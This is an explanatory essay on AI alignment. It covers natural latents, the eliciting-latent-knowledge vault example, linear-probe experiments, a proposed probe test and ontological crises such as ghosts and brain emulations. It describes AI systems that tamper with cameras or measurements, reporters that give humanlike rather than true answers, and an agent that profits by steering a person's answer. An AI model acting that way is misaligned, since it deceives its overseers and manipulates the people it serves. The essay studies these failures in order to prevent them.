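In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI concepts to be alien, at least where it matters. A commenter on the post thinks an AI may well have a recognisable concept of an electron, but expects less overlap with human concepts when they concern possible actions, and less still when they mix in facts about the thinker itself. For example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". This ordering roughly matches the one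 above, and it puts the conclusions of someone's reflection among the concepts least likely to be shared.

### When the agent predicts better than Ada

The theorem requires the two models to agree only about X₁ and X₂. This partly answers the objection that a capable AI will predict the world better than Ada does, so their models won't agree on the observables. The AI can be far better than Ada at interpreting blood tests without this affecting a concept that is redundant across things they both predict equally well, such as who will appear in which photograph.

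Commenters on *Natural Latents* hoped that rough agreement would be enough, so that people's concepts would have to map onto a superintelligence's wherever it wasn't much better at prediction. A coauthor replied that the theorems aren't always robust to this kind of approximation, but that a version based on Solomonoff's approach to probability is.

Their own counterexample, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), can easily be adapted to Ada's family. Her sister keeps a diary file of a million random-looking bits and emails her a copy. Ada is almost certain that the copy is exact, and the agent is almost certain that a faulty server replaced it with noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. But in Ada's model both files contain the whole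 diary, so the diary is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. In the agent's model the files have nothing in common, so an empty latent is just as natural, and the two concepts differ by a million bits.

Commenters on the post doubted that this is a defect, since the two reasoners have very different beliefs and may be right to use different concepts. A person who took both views seriously would probably keep two sets of concepts and assign a probability to each. That seems a fair reply about the server, where looking at the two files would settle the matter. It is less reassuring for a designer who wants a lasting guarantee, because 50 bits of evidence can move a reasoner from one view to the other, and an agent that keeps learning will receive far more than that.

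Wentworth and Lorell consider using a different measure of closeness, requiring latents to be robust to updates, or defining everything relative to one true distribution. They later added a bound for one way of constructing latents, but call it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) has a more encouraging result. If a latent stays natural when the weights in a mixture of distributions change, it is natural over each distribution in the mixture. A concept of Ada's that met this condition would be natural whether or not the server was faulty, but the diary doesn't meet it.

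### From a shared concept to a pointer

Even when every condition holds, the theorem only shows that some function maps the agent's latents to Ada's concept. A designer still has to find that function and attach the goal to its output. In the two-camera example, the function is "ignore the blackbird", but in a model with billions of internal quantities it could be far too complicated for anyone to write down. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents "still need to do the hard work" of matching words to natural latents.

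The theory could make that work easier. If the agent's latent is natural too, it matches Ada's one to one, and if both have just two values, a single labelled example shows which value means "happy". This may be part of how babies learn from so few examples. But one example doesn't show which latent is the right one. The health, income and happiness of Ada's sister may each be natural over some pair of records, and on a good day all three are high. To tell them apart, the examples have to include days when she is ill but happy, or rich but miserable.

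*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) makes the fairly modest claim that the theory lets people say "anything at all" about the concepts inside one agent on the basis of simple conditions on another agent's concepts. Asked about applications to safety, one author replied that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models is "probably very deeply confused", and that the plan is to finish a general theory of agency first. A designer who has to decide about a language model before that theory is finished will need to test the model itself.

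## Testing whether a trained model tracks what people mean

The obvious test of a model, asking it questions and checking the answers, may not be enough, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their report for the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, is about how to get a model to give people information that it has and they can't see.

### Two reporters with the same answers

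In the report's main example, an AI operates the locks and other devices of a vault to protect a diamond. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best. A plan too complicated for anyone to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent this tampering somewhere in its internal state. The designers therefore train a *reporter*, an extra component that uses that state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

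Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* works out each variable in the human's model from variables in the predictor's. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions. It works out what a person would believe after seeing them.

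During training, people know what happened, so their beliefs are true and the human simulator and the direct translator give identical answers. Mistakes in the data favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 cases out of 10,000, it can copy all ten mistakes and get a perfect score, while the direct translator's correct answers to those ten are marked wrong.

If Ada's sister forced a smile, a human simulator asked whether she was happy would answer "yes". A goal based on that answer would refer to what somebody would believe about the sister rather than whether she was happy.

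Better data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Someone could operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that other viewers would miss, and label the results. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a more careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human might think of. If AI assistants taught people more tricks, the reporter could simulate the better-informed people, and it would still miss tampering that relied on something nobody had learned.

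Designers could also penalise complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the size of that model is fixed, while the translator grows with the predictor. If the simulator takes a million parameters and the translator takes ten for each variable in the predictor, the penalty favours the translator only if the predictor has fewer than 100,000 variables.

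One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with the same video, one where the diamond is safe and one where somebody has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, must give the same answer for both, so the designer can reward reporters whose answers differ between the two. This seems useful, although a reporter could respond to an irrelevant difference, such as the state of the camera's software.

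### Deferring to future people

Christiano and colleagues only try to get honest answers to concrete questions with clear answers. "What would Ada conclude after a century of thought?" isn't one of those. They suggest that the concrete answers might nevertheless be enough to define a utility function:

1. The AI predicts many possible futures. Ada asks ordinary questions about the versions of herself that exist in them tomorrow, such as whether they have eaten and whether anyone has hurt them. She picks the one she would most like to hand the decision to, or picks somebody else.
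2. The AI predicts whom that person would hand the decision to next, using the same set of possible futures.
3. This continues for a long time, and the AI takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

Today's Ada only has to judge what happens to her over the next day. The AI doesn't have to predict the last person's opinions in detail either. It can keep people safe and acquire resources, then use the resources once people have worked out what they want.

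The questions also have to establish that tomorrow's Ada is the same person as today's. Christiano and colleagues want honest answers to reveal whether she looks the same because nothing unusual happened to her or because somebody replaced her with a double chosen for the resemblance. This is a causal pointer made of many short links, and errors can build up along it. If each daily choice has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking someone whose judgement has gone wrong, the chance of a year without an error is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69 per cent. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already face it, since their choices each day affect who they will be the next day.

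Manipulation that nobody can detect is a bigger worry. In one of the report's examples, a person watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. No concrete question would reveal the cause. Beforehand, the person didn't care which advertisement they watched, so the proposed remedy is to consider how they would have turned out after watching each of the alternatives. If 99 of 100 resulting versions think the paperclips are a bad idea, the AI shouldn't act on the opinion of the remaining one.

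But averaging can also give the wrong answer when the sane version of a person is in the minority. If most possible mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, for example, the version who breathes ordinary air would be the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI override the average in favour of conditions like those humans are adapted to. They also want each future to be judged by someone who doesn't live in it, so that the AI gains nothing by making the people who do live there easy to please. They admit that all of this relies on the AI answering questions about what would have happened otherwise, which it may be unable to do.

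### Whether easy cases can settle the hard ones

Matching the predictor's variables to the human's is the part of the problem called *ontology identification*. There is an argument that no automatic procedure can do this matching safely from a finite set of easy cases.

A reporter is *conservative* if it never answers yes when the truth is no, and *helpful* if it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. If some procedure always produces a reporter that is both, every new yes is correct, so the designers can add those cases to the easy set and run the procedure again. As long as they can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the remaining cases, there is no apparent reason for the process to stop before it has answered all of them correctly, though nobody has proved that it would get that far.

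Some of those cases would require people to decide what their concepts mean. Imagine surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. To distinguish the two cases, the procedure needs information about what people value in dogs and diamonds. The easy cases were plain factual questions, so it is unclear where that information could have come from. Those who make the argument conclude that the procedure can't exist, though they have no formal proof.

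Critics reply that the definition only covers questions with objective answers, so the doubtful cases don't belong in the set. A reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could stick to futures where the answer is clearly yes. The response is that a reporter also needs to know people's values to decide which cases to call ambiguous.

The critics seem right about diamonds, since a planner can easily avoid strange ones. Doubtful cases about a person are harder to avoid, because Ada may have a stroke whatever the agent does. The argument also depends heavily on the word "never". If each round has a 1 per cent chance of adding a false yes, the chance of having none after 100 rounds is 37 per cent. Methods with ordinary statistical reliability therefore avoid the paradox, but they don't provide the guarantee.

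### Models that represent one thing and answer another

In experiments, the reporter is usually a *linear probe*. Researchers record a model's internal activations as a list of numbers *x* and fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w* · *x* + *b* is high when some property is present. They often evaluate the probe by its *AUC*, the probability that a random case with the property scores higher than a random case without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

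Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compares probes with the answers of six language models, before and after the *post-training* that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not, and often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but it improved judgements about whether negated statements are true. On that task, probes found the truth almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models gave poor answers, which post-training corrected.

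Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one set of training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages. So even correct labels can teach a model a rule that gives reversed answers on other kinds of text. A designer who tested the model only on news would have thought the pointer worked.

In an older experiment, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created a conflict between models' knowledge and their answers. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They then fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. Such a probe might have learned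 to track either the correct answer or what the model is about to say, which is a small version of the choice between the two reporters.

Mostly it had learned the correct answer, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When they fitted it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75 per cent. The AUC was 0.53 at the bottom of that gap and 0.87 at the top, so this means roughly

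0.53 + 0.75 × (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.79

One method that used no labels to find its direction recovered only 15 per cent when they fitted it on all the examples.

Later methods get more than a single score out of a model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) lists LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a decoder to interpret activations. Its own method trains an alternate personality inside the model to report what the model knows. All three are closer to the 2021 reporter than a probe is, but they also have more capacity to learn the human simulator.

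Bob's mistakes are simple, and people can easily check the sums. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is closer to the vault example. It gives the detector a small set of trusted examples with no tampering and a large untrusted set in which some of the measurements are fake. Labeling the tampering would require another measurement, and the benchmark is meant for techniques that work even when an AI can tamper with that one too.

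### Old probes on retrained models

These experiments with Bob and Alice used one fixed model at a time, but a pointer has to keep working after the model learns more. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this by fitting probes for harmful requests on four base models and applying them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that its developer had made by training the base on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger model.

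The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests turned by 17° to 35°, but this hardly affected the probes. Their AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the original base models, and it changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. If only the rotation mattered, a 30° turn would leave cos 30°, or 87 per cent, of the separation between the two classes. The probes kept 88 to 98 per cent in the reasoning models, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions they ignore.

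That is good evidence that a probe's reading can survive retraining, but it is less clear what the probes detect. The first set of prompts pairs questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", and on these the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On the second set, the advantage fell as low as 0.03 for one model. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sound harmful, and 38 to 68 per cent after transfer to the reasoning models. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. This looks a lot like the human simulator, and it also survived retraining.

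Some other probes lose accuracy when the model is trained further or its prompt changes. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one type of probe for predicting whether a model will solve a task fell from an AUC of 0.67 early in training to 0.56 at the end, while another type stayed at about 0.75. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe that scored at least 0.77 on a model's original states scored between 0.16 and 0.73 after the prompt was adapted. Padding the original prompt to the same length lowered scores by a similar amount. A probe may therefore fail only because the prompt's length has changed.

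*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) takes a sensible precaution before applying a truth probe to fine-tuned versions of a model. It fits the probe on 1,600 statements, keeps only the layers where the AUC on those statements reaches 0.95, and checks that the probe generalises within the original model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) instead fits a new probe to each fine-tuned model, and finds that training a model to play historical characters mostly leaves its internal representation of truth intact. This shows that the concept is still there, which is a weaker result than showing that a probe fitted to the original model can still detect it.

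### Concepts about people

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, look for something much closer to Ada, namely a model's beliefs about the person it is talking to. After a conversation, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as education and intent. They then compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers. A second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation has to reproduce the first copy's answers from these numbers alone.

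Researchers can also use the numbers to change the belief. Adding the right direction to one model's state flipped its answer about the chosen attribute 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a direction in the raw state and 13 per cent for a random one. Answers about unrelated attributes flipped 37 per cent of the time, so the edit wasn't very specific. Changing what the model believed about the user's intentions also changed whether it refused the same harmful request.

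How examples are collected can affect whether a probe works on ordinary text. In the same paper, probes fitted on prompts that state the user's attributes outright scored 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.43 on natural conversations with the same model. A pointer fitted on sentences like "I'm Ada, and I own this orchard" could fail in the same way on Ada's ordinary letters.

Holmov and colleagues also report that separately trained models represent their users with a shared geometry. That would help designers reuse a pointer in a new model, unless the agreement only comes from similar training text. The method measures the model's estimate of who the user is, with no ground truth to compare it against. Some directions also fail to transfer between models. Tsatsos recounts a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which directions that detect a hidden trigger transferred between models with different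 hidden goals when they shared a base model, but not when their base models differed.

Experiments with fictional people and games have a ground truth. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) finds that probes on many parts of a video-processing model can decode what a story's protagonist believes. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), probes recovered an opponent's hidden type and strategy more accurately than the model could state them. A similar classifier given only the visible game information stayed near chance on the opponent's type, so the model had apparently inferred the type itself.

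*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) shows why that control is important. It re-examines a claim that models monitor conflicts between their own beliefs, and finds that classifiers given only the entities named in the input predict the result at least as well as the models do. A probe for Ada's approval would likewise have to outperform a classifier that had learned "Ada usually dislikes sales".

### A test with a person in it

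The first step in a proper test is to choose a concept. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, lists examples for working through the theory of natural latents but reports no experiments. The examples include balls in general and a particular ball called Bluey, dogs and a particular dog called Fido, an enclosed gas, monogamy, and consciousness. The post criticizes work on the theory for rarely dealing with fuzzy concepts like friendship.

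Ada is like Fido, but what she would approve of is nearer to the fuzzy end. One commenter suggests adding honesty, and asks whether a person who sets an ant trap is being dishonest. Another says the word "dishonest" already implies that the behaviour is bad. A concept like honesty makes a poor first test because the people scoring it will disagree about the right answers.

"The owner of this account has agreed to the plan" would be better. An experiment could go like this:

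1. Volunteers decide whether to accept an offer and record the decision privately. Messages about it then come from their accounts, but in some cases a partner who wants the other outcome writes them. The files contain enough clues to reveal this to an expert. A panel of ordinary readers says what it believes.
2. The researchers fit a probe for the owner's real decision, using only cases where the panel is right, and fix its layer and threshold.
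3. They test it on cases where the panel is wrong.
4. They train the model further on other material.
5. They apply the old probe unchanged, with prompts of the same form and length.
6. They compare it with the recorded decisions, with a text-only classifier, and with a new probe that they fit to the retrained model using true answers, including some where the panel was wrong.

The researchers need to report results separately for the cases where the panel is wrong. Suppose the panel is right in 900 of 1,000 test cases. A probe that perfectly predicts the panel's belief gets 90 per cent overall, so it looks better than one that tracks the real decision with 85 per cent accuracy whether or not the panel is right. But on the 100 cases where the panel is wrong, the first probe gets none right and the second gets 85.

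| Old probe where the panel is wrong | New probe on the same cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly right | The reading survived this training |
| Near chance | Mostly right | The model still represents the decision, but the old probe no longer finds it |
| Near chance | Near chance | The model has lost the information, or stores it in a way that linear probes miss |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly right | The old probe follows what a reader would believe |

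Researchers have carried out most of these steps, but on different concepts:

| Experiment | What the probe looks for | Ground truth | Old probe on a retrained model | Misleading cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | The correct answer to a question | Yes | No | The model's answers mislead |
| Tsatsos | Harmful requests | Moderators' labels | Yes | Harmless requests sound harmful |
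| Laubrock | Whether an AI wrote a text, and whether a statement is true | Yes | Yes | The models' answers mislead |
| Holmov and colleagues | The model's beliefs about its user | No | No | None |
| *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* | An opponent's type and strategy | Yes | No | The opponent's type is hidden |

None of them tracks a concept about a particular person through retraining and then tests it in cases where people would be fooled. The experiment above would need no new technique, so this gap looks fairly easy to fill.

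### How far a pass could be trusted

Passing the test would mostly show that the probe works on cases that nobody had selected to fool it. But an agent that uses the probe as its goal will search for plans with high scores. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, and Ada would approve of ten. The probe accepts nine of those ten and wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the rest, which is about ten more. More than half of the accepted plans are then bad, even though the probe classifies about 99.9 per cent of all plans correctly. If the agent picks the plan with the highest score, the chance that it is bad could be even higher.

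The test also covers only tricks the partners could think of. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam designed for people is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. A probe that spots fifty forged letters may be relying on something else the letters have in common, even though a person who spotted the same fifty would probably understand forgery.

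Further training is also a milder change than an ontological crisis. Tsatsos's successor models had the same architecture and number of activations as their base models, so the old weights could still be applied. A model built from scratch may have no matching activations, in which case the designer would have to find Ada again with new examples.

Volunteers could actually spend a week thinking about the offer before they record a decision, but if a deliberation were too long to carry out, there would be no decision to score the probe against.

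## Deciding what to do when nothing fits, or too much does

Sometimes a search of the agent's model finds nothing because the thing being searched for doesn't exist. Suppose Ada believes her father's ghost walks in the orchard, and she wants him to be at peace. The agent's model contains Ada, the trees and her father's grave, but no ghost. The model is right about this, so a better probe or translation wouldn't help.

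### Caring about ghosts

Wentworth raises this kind of case in *The Pointers Problem*. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, an AI can't satisfy that value by faking a message from the dead, but it can't make any ghosts happier either. Wentworth calls it a "type error" to ask whether the world satisfies such values, using the programming term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

The agent could delete the ghost from Ada's utility function and act on what remains. Suppose she values keeping the orchard at 3 for the fruit, and another 7 because a sale would drive her father's ghost from his home. She values the money from a sale at 5. Keeping the orchard is therefore better by 10 to 5, but deleting the ghost leaves only the 3 for the fruit, so the agent sells.

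Whether this helps Ada depends on where the 7 came from. A commenter on Demski's essay about the pointers problem gives the example of someone lighting incense for ghosts. That person might also be following custom, or might just like incense. Since there are no ghosts, something else must explain the behaviour, and part of that explanation may be a value worth serving. If Ada's 7 is mostly love for her father, it should still hold without the ghost, and the agent should keep the orchard.

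Demski thinks the simple ghost example is too easy and offers two harder versions. In the first, nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives that way. An agent could still cope if it could predict how people would change their minds on learning the truth. In the second, people wouldn't trust that change. Learning the truth would make their beliefs incoherent, and they can't say now that whatever they eventually settled on would be good. They would want to think hard about it first, with philosophical help. An agent that acted on Ada's predicted first reaction would mistake shock for a considered judgement.

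Another commenter replies that few of a person's values depend on the ghost. Someone who stops believing in ghosts still makes decisions partly out of a wish to protect their family. Somebody could invent a mind whose values nearly all depend on one false belief, but the commenter doesn't find that very worrying. Pärnpuu similarly observes that his own dislike of stealing has several reasons behind it and would probably survive the loss of any one of them.

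This seems right about most people and most false beliefs. But it doesn't answer Demski's harder version, because in that version the person distrusts whatever remains. It is also less reassuring about an agent with a hand-written utility function, since that function may contain only one reason for each thing the agent values.

A goal that refers to Ada's deliberation has an advantage here, because she can learn that there is no ghost and then reflect on it. Demski similarly recommends that an AI learn how people think they *ought* to respond when something they value turns out not to exist. In reply, Wentworth agrees that there is no obviously correct way to handle such cases.

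### How people have coped

People sometimes stop believing in something they valued and still carry on. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who stops believing but goes on helping the poor, now out of common decency.

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai doubts that loss of faith is much of a crisis. The believer's model of the world contained gods, herself, other people and "dumb matter", and she has only changed the number of gods to zero. As an example of a severe crisis, he imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its world model contains everyday objects, people and pets, until a prankster replaces it with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects as input, so the robot crashes when the new model supplies particles instead.

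A commenter on the post thinks Wei Dai is wrong about which case is harder. If coins are real, some arrangement of particles is a coin, and the robot could in principle find it, but there is nothing to find if part of an ontology isn't real at all. Both seem right about different things. The robot's whole goal stops working at once, while most of the believer's goal still works. But the repair to the robot's goal has a correct answer, whereas no discovery about the world will tell the believer what to put in the place of God.

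Wei Dai also argues that people have never made the change that crashed the robot. They keep their everyday ontology and values, and add rules for consulting physics when it helps them make predictions, so they don't have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. This weakens the evidence from people who learn about atoms and still recognise their mothers, since they never had to define their mothers in terms of atoms. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, an essay on The Anarchist Library, suggests that people survive these crises *because* their utility functions are imperfect. If so, a designer who wants an agent with one precise utility function may be leaving out what makes people resilient.

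### Rescuing a utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X.

Yudkowsky imagines that people value warmth for its own sake and want the world outside them to be warm. Physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and someone might despair because there is "really" no heat. He replies that physics only shows that heat has parts. The claim that heat can't matter if it has parts is a value judgement, and people can reject it.

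The rule isn't a theorem, because a person confused by the discovery could, without inconsistency, end up valuing the motion of particles or stop caring about warmth altogether. Someone who had reached either outcome would see no reason to switch to the other. Yudkowsky therefore argues to people who are still confused that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing.

Sometimes there is no Y. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that caloric was the valuable thing. After learning that no such fluid exists, they could look for whatever resembles it most, perhaps electricity. Or they could return to their feelings about warmth, which came before the theory, and attach those to the motion of particles. Yudkowsky finds the second option more appealing. He gives the same advice to someone who thought goodness was whatever God commands and then lost their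 faith.

For Ada, the nearest thing to her father's ghost might be a chatbot trained on his letters, and an agent that looked for the closest match would work to keep the chatbot content. An agent that went back to her earlier feelings would instead find her love for her father and the trees he planted. This is clearly better, but an agent whose utility function just refers to a ghost has no such feelings to go back to, unless it can also find Ada and work out why she cared.

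An agent could also go back too far. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped cause opposition to slavery, through the belief that God created all souls equal. An agent that threw out every moral conclusion with a false premise in its history might throw out opposition to slavery. He leaves open how many of a person's explicit moral theories to preserve. One suggestion is to let a single person review the results of the different methods and reject any that horrify them. The objection is that an ancient Greek might have been horrified to see how little the future would think of a glorious death in battle.

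Scientists make similar choices about words. Chemists gave up "phlogiston", the substance that burning things supposedly released, but physicists kept "atom" after they found that atoms have parts, even though the word comes from the Greek for "indivisible". This may be because more of what people had said about atoms was still true. But counting true claims is a poor guide to values. A computer copy of Ada might remember her childhood and prefer the same trees, but the only doubtful claim might be that it feels anything, and that claim could matter more than all the rest.

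### One name and several Adas

An *emulation* is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain. Suppose that one day the agent's model contains Ada's living body, an emulation made from a scan of her brain, and a second emulation that has since led a different life. All three answer to "Ada", remember giving the agent its instructions, and may disagree about the orchard. (If two of them were exact duplicates, de Blanc's translation would have no way to choose between them.)

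Reference can also fail when one person changes, without any copying. Pärnpuu imagines a health-care agent that defines humans as biological organisms with features such as certain body parts and temperatures. That definition works until people replace much of their bodies with machinery, and then the agent could harm a cyborg during surgery. He also describes a 2016 post in which Stuart Armstrong treats this sort of failure as an ontological crisis, where an AI learns to rely on regularities in its training environment and misbehaves in a wider environment that lacks them. One such regularity is that each mind has one body, which is why the labelled photographs of Ada couldn't separate her mind from her body. The concept extrapolation that Franklin and colleagues call for would have to settle how a concept applies when such regularities fail.

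The problem gets worse when a goal refers to many people. A commenter on Wei Dai's post asks how anyone could weigh everybody's views equally, in a democracy or in coherent extrapolated volition, once people can copy themselves. Suppose Ada, her brother and her niece vote on the orchard, and only the brother wants to sell. If he makes nine copies of himself, he and the copies have ten of the twelve votes. A rule that makes the ten share one vote removes his reason to cheat. But after twenty years of separate lives they may be ten different people, and the rule would still give each of them only a tenth of a vote.

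Wei Dai expects the human habit of keeping the old ontology to fail for cases like these, and for minds that merge into groups without clear boundaries. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a bayesianinvestor.com blog post, objects that the usual examples of such crises have fairly obvious resolutions, and describes one that its author doesn't know how to resolve.

### Where the boundary goes

More facts about emulations might not settle whether they count as Ada. The first section compared a diamond-making agent's question about carbon-14 with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Arbital explains how redefining such a category in terms of smaller parts involves a value judgement.

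Suppose an agent's old model contained whole persons, but its new one contains brain regions and mental abilities, so it has to redefine "person" in those terms. According to Arbital, chimpanzees have empathy and can plan towards a goal, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language (language in which one phrase can contain another of the same kind). A definition that requires recursive language excludes chimpanzees, while one that requires only planning and empathy includes them. Both definitions cover practically every adult human the agent has dealt with, so its past use of "person" doesn't favour either. By choosing one, the agent decides how much chimpanzees matter, perhaps without anyone noticing.

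Fixing the definition of "person" as people use it today would be risky. Pärnpuu points out that a few hundred years ago, the word didn't include slaves in several parts of the world, and that people today would regard a machine built on that definition as a disaster. But an agent that simply follows usage is also risky, because people place less value on civilians' lives in wartime. He fears what a far more powerful agent would do if it copied them.

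Arbital suggests separating the clear cases from the doubtful ones. A diamond-maker could first attach its goal to carbon-12, which is certainly carbon, then identify the unusual isotopes and ask about them. In the orchard, the agent could serve the woman who has lived one continuous life and can still speak for herself, and treat emulations as doubtful. That gives it a clear goal for most ordinary decisions, but it still needs a policy for the doubtful cases.

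### Comparing the fallbacks

Suppose an agent's goal is to help a certain group of people, and it could replace all of them with emulations. It gives a probability of 0.6 that emulations count as the people its designers meant. Emulating everyone is worth 10 if emulations count and −100 if they don't, because the agent has then destroyed everyone it was meant to help. Leaving people as they are is worth 5 in either case. Asking them reduces the value of the outcome by 1, and for now assume that the answer is always right.

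emulate: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34

leave: 5

ask, then act on the answer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 7

| Fallback | What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Best available translation | Treats the likelier reading as certain, and emulates everyone | −34 |
| Weighted mix | Weighs both readings, and leaves people as they are | 5 |
| Stopping | Does nothing | 5, if nobody was relying on it |
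| Asking | Emulates people only if they say that emulations count | 7 |

The best available translation does badly because it turns a probability of 0.6 into certainty, so the agent compares 10 with 5 and never considers the −100.

The weighted mix avoids the disaster, but the agent may miss the value of asking. An answer is useful only if 0.6 is a probability. If it is a degree, like one reading of the 0.503 from de Blanc's corridor, then emulating everyone is worth −34 whatever the answer, and asking only subtracts 1, so the agent never asks. Arbital recommends asking the programmers over optimising a probabilistic mix, especially when the readings call for different strategies.

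The advantage of asking doesn't depend much on the figure of 0.6. If the probability that emulations count is *p*, emulating is worth 110*p* − 100 and asking is worth 5*p* + 4, so asking is the best option for any *p* between 0.2 and about 0.99.

Stopping is safe only if the agent's work can wait. The change-collecting robot can crash without hurting anyone, but if the agent in the orchard runs the irrigation pumps, the trees may die while it waits for instructions. The agent also has to know that something is wrong, or it will have no reason to stop or ask. Pärnpuu reproduces Armstrong's 2011 ranking of how dangerous an AI might be after an ontological crisis. Armstrong rates an AI that can no longer understand the world as no danger, and gives the highest rating to one whose utility function has picked up a lot of noise, because the change is difficult to detect.

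### When the answer can't settle it

People can also give wrong answers. Suppose they are right with probability *r* in either case, and the agent always acts on what they say. Its expected value is then

0.6 × [10*r* + 5(1 − *r*)] + 0.4 × [5*r* − 100(1 − *r*)] − 1 = 45*r* − 38

This exceeds 5 only if *r* is above about 0.956. Few people could claim to be that reliable about whether a computer program would be them. If people are right nine times out of ten, asking and obeying is worth 2.5, and the agent should leave everyone as they are. The agent also has to find the right people to ask, which is the reference problem again.

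Asking an emulation whether it is Ada wouldn't help. It has her memories and her way of speaking, so it will claim to be her whether or not it is what she meant by "me".

There may not be a right answer. Wei Dai suggests that there may be no sufficiently principled way to translate human values into a new ontology. A commenter thinks the trouble is instead that too many goals would fit, because the main requirement on a new goal for the robot is that it should still collect change in its old surroundings. If this is also true of people, Ada may be choosing where the boundary goes when she answers, rather than reporting something already settled.

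That gives the agent a reason to influence her. Suppose it treats her answer as *making* emulations count, and it can talk her into saying yes. Steering her is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 7 for a neutral question. If it instead treats her answer as evidence of a view she already held, a yes it coaxed out of her is no evidence, and emulating everyone is still worth −34. Designers should prefer the second arrangement, but it only works if she held a view before the agent spoke to her.

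And sometimes nobody can answer. Suppose Ada has had a severe stroke and will die within days. Scanning her brain would produce an emulation, but would kill her sooner. If the emulation counts as her, the scan is worth 10. If not, she has lost her last days, which is worth −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. The same probability of 0.6 now favours the drastic option:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4

Leaving Ada alone is no longer clearly the cautious choice, because if the emulation would be Ada, doing nothing lets her die. The result also depends on the value assigned to losing a few days of life after a stroke. If that value is −15 or worse, the scan is no longer worth it. Somebody has to choose the value, and Ada is the obvious person.

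So the designer should ask Ada while she is well, and before the agent can influence her. Patients already leave such instructions for their doctors. She could say whether an emulation may speak for her, whose answer counts if she and a copy disagree, and what should happen to the orchard if she no longer recognises it. Her answers will only cover cases that somebody thought to describe to her, and she may not know what to say about some of those.
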